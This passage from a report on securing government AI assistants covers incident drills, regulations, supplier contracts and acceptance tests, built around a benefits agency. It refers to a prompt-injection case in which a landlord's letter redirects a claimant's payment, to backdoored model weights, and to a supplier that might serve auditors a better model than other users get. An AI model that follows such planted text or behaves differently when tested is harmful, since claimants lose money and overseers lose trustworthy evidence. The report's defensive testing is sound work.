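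None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was still their choice. Combining penalties with protected disclosure needs care, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to search its old logs, which is how OpenAI found this breach.

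### Plans that nobody had tested

The mailbox delay was an ordinary failure, and such failures can matter as much as those specific to AI. In September 2025, CISA published lessons from a breach at an unnamed US federal agency. Intruders had entered through a flaw in GeoServer, a mapping program, 11 days after the flaw was disclosed, and went undetected for about three weeks. The agency had not continuously reviewed alerts from its own security software.

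The agency had a response plan but had never tested it. The plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help or giving helpers access to the agency's security tools, so CISA's investigators lost time while the agency arranged this. A single exercise with an outside team would probably have exposed the problem.

Australia had similar warnings. In self-assessments published in 2024 by the national audit office (ANAO), 82% of the federal bodies covered said they had an incident response plan. But when the office examined Services Australia and the financial crime agency AUSTRAC, it found that neither was well placed to keep services running or recover after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025 (IDM,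 *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*), so a shorter legal deadline would not by itself help an agency in its position.

Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter, along with practical drills. The benefits agency could place a harmless false page in a test copy of its library, send a warning to its public security mailbox on a Friday night, and time four things:

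- how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act on it
- how long staff need to revoke the assistant's credentials and confirm that it has stopped
- how long they need to list every answer that used the page
- how long they need to send a first report to the right authority

The exercise should also include a full day without the assistant. In October 2026, Australia took several government websites offline for urgent patching after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The agency may also have to take its assistant offline at short notice. Caseworkers who have not read a claim file unaided for a year may need much longer than five minutes per request, and the agency should find that out before it has to decide whether to keep using a faulty assistant or work without one.

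## Government requirements, contracts and how to judge whether they are met

The benefits agency can decide how often to hold exercises like these. Governments impose other requirements, which differ in who has to obey them and what happens to anyone who doesn't. Meeting them all would not prove that the assistant is secure, so the agency also needs contracts that give it evidence and a test that the system could fail.

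### Law, directives and voluntary guidance

A regulator or court can enforce a law against anyone the law covers. A binding directive is an order within government, so US civilian agencies have to obey one from CISA, for example, but private companies do not. Voluntary guidance has no force until a law, a directive or a contract requires people to follow it.

| Requirement | Force | Who has to follow it | Status |
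|---|---|---|---|
| US: zero-trust plans under the defence authorisation act for 2022 | Law | The Pentagon and its components | In force |
| US: Pentagon zero-trust target | Internal requirement | Military services and defence agencies | Due by September 2027 |
| US: Directive 26-04 on software flaws | Binding directive | Federal civilian agencies | Issued June 2026 |
| US: Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
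| US: control overlays for AI | Guidance | Nobody yet | Partial outline; final versions planned for 2027 |
| UK: Government Cyber Action Plan | Government policy | Departments and other public bodies | Under way |
| UK: AI security code of practice | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Published January 2025 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Law, if Parliament passes it | Essential services and some suppliers | In the House of Lords in autumn 2026 |
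| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Original start date August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |

### The Pentagon's 2027 target

The US military has the most detailed zero-trust requirements. ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?* explains that the NSA's guidelines divide the work into 152 activities in five phases. The military services and other defence components must meet the standards for 91 of these activities on their office networks by September 2027, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. Of these 91, the first 14 belong to a discovery phase, in which an organisation lists its data, users, devices and software. Another 36 are in Phase One and 41 are in Phase Two.

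The remaining 61 activities lead to an advanced level. Slides by Resnick (2025), of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, set fiscal year 2032 as the date for reaching it on ordinary IT systems. They also give provisional dates of 2030 and 2033 for the two levels on operational technology, the systems that run machinery. The target applies to defence components, although ITPro describes it as mandatory for US organisations in critical sectors.

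The deadline will be hard to meet. The Coast Guard says it is behind schedule and has 300 applications to move to modern identity checks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. It recently modernised one application in three weeks instead of the expected one or two years. Even at that speed, 300 applications would take one team 900 weeks. With about 43 weeks left, the Coast Guard would need 21 teams in parallel, or fewer if it retires or merges many of the applications.

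### A three-day deadline for dangerous flaws

An executive order in June 2026 gave CISA and White House officials 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to protect critical systems, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and industry to coordinate on new software flaws and decide which to fix first. The order's government reviews of AI models before release are voluntary for developers.

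On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The ranking depends on four factors, listed by FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public
- whether attackers are already using the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
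- how much damage it can do

CISA's directive gives agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. CISA's Chris Butera said it preferred three days to 24 hours because the longer deadline was fast but still achievable, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which leads people to find more flaws and leaves less time to fix them.

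If the benefits agency tests an urgent patch for one day on a few machines, it has two days to install it everywhere else. Finishing within those three days would be faster than the five days attackers took on average to exploit a new flaw in 2023, but slower than the fastest attackers. The directive is also little help against a backdoor in a model's weights, because there is usually no public warning to trigger the deadline and no patch to install.

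The directive does not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that contractors who run agency systems can help the agencies comply, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP is making its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Like the framework, it describes results to aim for and lets organisations choose the controls. The 2025 version is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to publish a fuller one in 2026.

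The control overlays are more specific. Each one adjusts the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five proposed uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, without changing any controls, to follow the executive order that made "super intelligence" the US government's term for AI.

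An annotated outline by NIST (2026) for a January workshop gives the first examples. It covers only predictive AI, such as the benefits agency's fraud detector. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the end of June, but the project's page still offered the January outline in late October. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which the assistant needs, are due later, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

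### One general control adapted to AI

Control AC-06 in the catalogue applies least privilege to users and to programs acting for them. NIST's outline keeps that rule and adds advice on applying it to predictive AI.

| What the outline adds | What it would mean for the fraud detector |
|---|---|
| Models, pipelines and AI agents need defined access rights too | The job that trains the detector has its own entry in the list of permissions |
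| Organisations should consider separate identities for training, running and monitoring a model | Three accounts replace one shared "AI platform" account |
| Service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources | The training account can read one approved dataset but no live claims |
| Permissions should change over the model's life | Access to the training data ends when training does |

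Suppose the agency has one account that can read case files, replace the model and delete logs. An intruder who took over the server could alter the next training set and erase the evidence. If training, the server and the monitoring software each had a separate account, the intruder could do neither. An auditor might still accept the single account under the general rule, because training needs the files, the server needs the model, and the monitoring software manages the logs.

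In the outline, organisations "consider" separate identities but are not required to use them. The agency should make them compulsory in its own policy so a reviewer can fail a system that shares an account. The adapted control still doesn't stop an authorised assistant from misusing access its task needs.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Government Cyber Action Plan is policy rather than law, so a department that does not meet it answers to ministers and central officials, not a court. The voluntary AI security code of practice has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, a major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests, and developers should help operators evaluate changes to a model.

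Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the Bill would extend existing, legally binding rules for essential services to data centres, larger managed service providers and critical suppliers, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Later regulations may also require organisations to put security terms in supplier contracts. The Bill would therefore affect the benefits agency mainly through the companies that run its systems.

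The Bill had reached report stage in the House of Lords by the autumn, according to another Mondaq article. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The details would come in later regulations.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets the most direct legal requirement. High-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their protections must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. Technical standards have to define what "appropriate" means in practice.

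The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for systems that assess eligibility for benefits. The European Commission's proposed delay would move this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original Act gives high-risk systems that public authorities already use until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

### Abu Dhabi's central programme

Abu Dhabi gives more of the work to one body, the Department of Government Enablement, which is responsible for securing AI at more than 50 government entities, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). Najyb Al Maskari, who leads the department's cybersecurity operations, listed monitoring, auditing, limits on what models can do, and the ability to shut them down as safeguards. His main concern was that an attacker could persuade an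 agent to take an action that appears authorised, as in the landlord's letter example.

Running shared systems centrally can save a lot of repeated work. If each of 50 agencies reviews 700 controls at two hours each, they spend 70,000 hours. If a central team runs shared systems that cover 500 of those controls, it can review them once in 1,000 hours. Each agency then needs 400 hours for the remaining 200 controls, which brings the total to 21,000 hours.

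Under central control, one mistake or stolen administrator account could affect all 50 agencies. The Abu Dhabi programme is an example of how to organise the work, but officials have described its protections without publishing test results, so it is not evidence that central control is safer.

### Contract terms for an AI supplier

If a company runs the model, the agency needs a contract that gives it information and powers it would otherwise lack. The periods below are based on judgement, and the agency should shorten them where the law requires.

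| Term | What the contract should require | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The agency can retrieve records of requests, documents, tool calls and model versions within an hour, going back at least 180 days. The supplier deletes prompt text after 30 days and never trains on it. | Investigators cannot tell which claims a fault affected |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes to weights, standing instructions, filters or settings, and keeps the old version available for 90 days. Urgent security fixes need notice the same day. | The model in use is not the one staff tested |
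| Incident notice | The supplier calls a staffed number within 24 hours of discovering a problem, even if there was no intruder. | The warning sits in a public mailbox, as in the Medicare case |
| Audit rights | The agency's testers may attack the service twice a year without announcing the date, within agreed limits. These rights also cover subcontractors. | The agency has only the supplier's own assurances |
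| Exit | The supplier returns records and fine-tuned weights in usable formats, continues the service for six months, then deletes its copies and confirms this in writing. | Leaving costs so much that the agency tolerates poor security |

Notice of changes is important because the agency's nightly run of invented claims would probably miss a change that affects few claims. The agency also needs to practice using the exit term. It could send 1% of its requests, or 1,000 a day, to a replacement model so that staff know the replacement works before they need it.

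A large supplier may refuse special terms for one agency, but agencies that buy together have more bargaining power. If the supplier still refuses an audit, agencies should treat the controls they cannot check as unproven and keep case files out of the service.

A supplier may also refuse to show auditors its weights. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The supplier first commits to an approved model, using a code that it cannot later match to different weights. For a request the auditor chooses, it then proves that

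C(x, w) = y

where x is the input, w is the secret weights, y is the answer, and C is the model's calculation written as additions and multiplications. The auditor can confirm that the approved model produced the answer without seeing w.

The researchers tested their framework on small models for tabular data and on an image classifier, and they recommend full proofs for occasional audits. This approach could suit the fraud detector, with an auditor choosing 50 scores a month to check. A proof identifies the model that ran, but it cannot show that the training data were clean or that the scores were fair.

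### An acceptance test the system could fail

Before the assistant goes live, a reviewer should ask for evidence that each main control exists, then try to make that control fail, because documents may be out of date. The Pentagon's Ryan McArthur complained that he could not make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*.

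| Control | Evidence to ask for | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data | The source and approver of 20 random policy pages | One employee adds a harmless false page to a test library | The assistant can find it before a second person approves it |
| Approved model | The registry entry and the hash of the running model | Change one byte of the model file on a test server and restart | The server loads the file |
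| Access to claims | Every identity and its permissions | Use one caseworker's token to request another's claim | Any record comes back |
| Control plane | The last 20 rule changes and who approved them | One administrator tries to change a rule alone | The change takes effect |
| Agent permissions | The list of tools and forbidden actions | Replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action | Any request succeeds |
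| Human approval | Rejection rates and time spent per decision | Plant 100 false changes of bank details | Staff reject fewer than 95, or any payment reaches the new account |
| Private data | The list of excluded files | Ask 100 questions about decoy claimants in excluded stores | One decoy detail appears in an answer or log |
| Logs | The list of recorded events | Give an analyst one request number | The analyst cannot reconstruct the request within 30 minutes |
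| Detection | Alarm rules and false-alarm rates | Copy 3,000 invented records at one a second | Nobody responds within an hour |
| Shutdown | The plan and the names of those on duty | Order a stop at night during a drill | The assistant can still act after five minutes |
| Supplier | The contract and emergency contacts | Report an invented fault on a Friday night | Nobody able to act replies within two hours |

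Fixed access rules give the same decision every time, so one attempt per rule is usually enough, but tests of people and models need more. If staff reject 95 of 100 planted changes, their true rejection rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The test therefore also checks that the payment is held until the claimant confirms the new account.

The reviewer could also run 300 hostile letters through the assistant. If none causes a harmful action, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar letters would succeed. But real attackers will write different letters, so this result cannot make up for a failed permissions test.

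The reviewer should run the tests on the live system where that is safe, using invented claimants and without telling the system's operators the date in advance. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software behaved differently during tests. An AI supplier could similarly send a known auditor's requests to a better model.

If a forbidden action succeeds, the launch should wait until engineers have fixed the fault and the reviewer has repeated the test. A less serious fault, such as a slow log search, could be fixed after launch by a set date. The system also needs retesting after it changes. NIST's outline recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The same schedule would suit this test. Two people working for two weeks would spend about 160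 hours on the test, compared with 1,400 hours to review all 700 controls once.

### Why a high maturity score can hide a failure

A maturity model describes stages of progress, and an organisation scores itself in each area. CISA's zero-trust model has four stages, from traditional to optimal. The scores help managers see where work has not started and where to spend money, but averaging them can hide a dangerous gap in one area.

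Suppose the benefits agency scores ten controls from 0 to 4. Nine get 4 and one gets 0, for a total of 36 out of 40, or 90%. If the zero is for agent permissions, the landlord's letter can still redirect a claimant's money. The acceptance test would block the launch because of that one failure.

A count of completed activities can also be high while a serious gap remains. A defence component that has completed 90 of its 91 activities is 99% finished by count, even if the missing one protects its control plane. Cloud One had a zero-trust design and a good official record before its reported breach.

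Greg Bird, a CISA official, made a similar point on 19 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he said agencies should show that their investments detect threats and limit attackers' movements, rather than count the tools they have installed. He also reported that by September, 90% of the large civilian agencies had begun implementing zero trust and were "well on their way" to the optimal level. But that figure is also a count, and it does not measure how many attacks the agencies' controls would stop.

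### What public auditors have found

The day before Bird spoke, *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had given a less favourable account. It compared the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected federal guidance. By August 2026, five agencies had addressed all of that guidance. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17. Officials' reasons for the gaps included limited staff and money.

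FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* lists the Social Security Administration, the closest US equivalent of the benefits agency, among the five. The headline overstates the result because GAO judged plans, not whether the controls worked. An agency could have weak security despite a complete plan, or good controls that it documented poorly.

Agencies' plans still have gaps. FedScoop reports that 13 agencies had documented the zero-trust maturity of all their most important systems, six of some, and three of none. GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the "actors" in their systems, meaning the people and programs that use them. Without this list, an agency cannot give each AI agent its own identity or tell when an unknown one appears.

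The Pentagon had similar problems. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (April 2025) examined 11 of 45 component plans and found that four did not meet the legal requirements. One component had not submitted a plan. Officials said, among other reasons, that they needed to identify all their technology before they could plan for zero trust. Eleven plans are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the rest, but they show that a missing inventory can delay the work that depends on it.

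Other audits looked more closely at controls in operation. In 2025, GAO reported that officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented the network security and data protection parts of a federal monitoring programme. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (June 2026) found that some agencies did not fully monitor their cloud security controls and some had not documented how to respond to incidents. A misled AI assistant adds to these older problems, and its operators need accurate inventories and working monitoring to contain it.

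### Do AI systems need separate security rules?

Some security specialists want to apply existing rules to AI, and others want new ones. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues for existing rules, describing the SP 800-53 controls as a common foundation for AI, with methods similar to those for other software. Many organisations already have staff and procedures for these controls. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) records that security practitioners asked the agency not to "reinvent the wheel", partly because security chiefs were already busy.

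The outline provides some support for this view. It works through 11 sample controls, none of which needs a change to the rule itself. It adds only explanation to ten of them, and for the control on vulnerability scanning it also specifies when to scan. Six of the 11 are outside the set that NIST normally recommends for moderate-risk systems, so an agency that applied only that set could miss them. The examples also cover only predictive AI, and agents may fit the catalogue less well.

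ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a report on a discussion among unnamed US federal practitioners, argues that older methods suit predictable software with clear boundaries, whereas AI agents may act differently each time. The practitioners therefore want separate rules for AI that address an agent's intent and behaviour as well as its access. The report describes their experience and opinions and does not compare such rules with existing ones.

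Britain's Parliament is having a similar dispute over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that some peers see the first draft as a missed chance to set standards for AI, while others in government do not want the Bill to cover too much. One peer proposed letting the state intervene if an AI model malfunctions or someone turns it into a weapon. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is a reasonable objection to a national off switch, but an agency should still be able to stop its own assistant.

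The example of the landlord's letter helps show how the two sides' claims differ. Existing least-privilege rules can justify removing the assistant's power to change bank details. But an auditor who applies them in the usual way may approve that power, because updating records is part of the assistant's job. The auditor needs AI-specific advice to know that a document can misdirect the assistant. They also need a specific test to find out whether such a document can cause a payment.

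For most controls, governments should keep the existing rules and add requirements and tests for AI. A second complete rulebook would make agencies document the same logins, patches and backups twice, and many have not yet finished the documentation they already owe. New rules make more sense where the existing ones leave a gap. For example, they could require suppliers to announce model changes, and require serious harm from an AI system to be reported even without a security breach.
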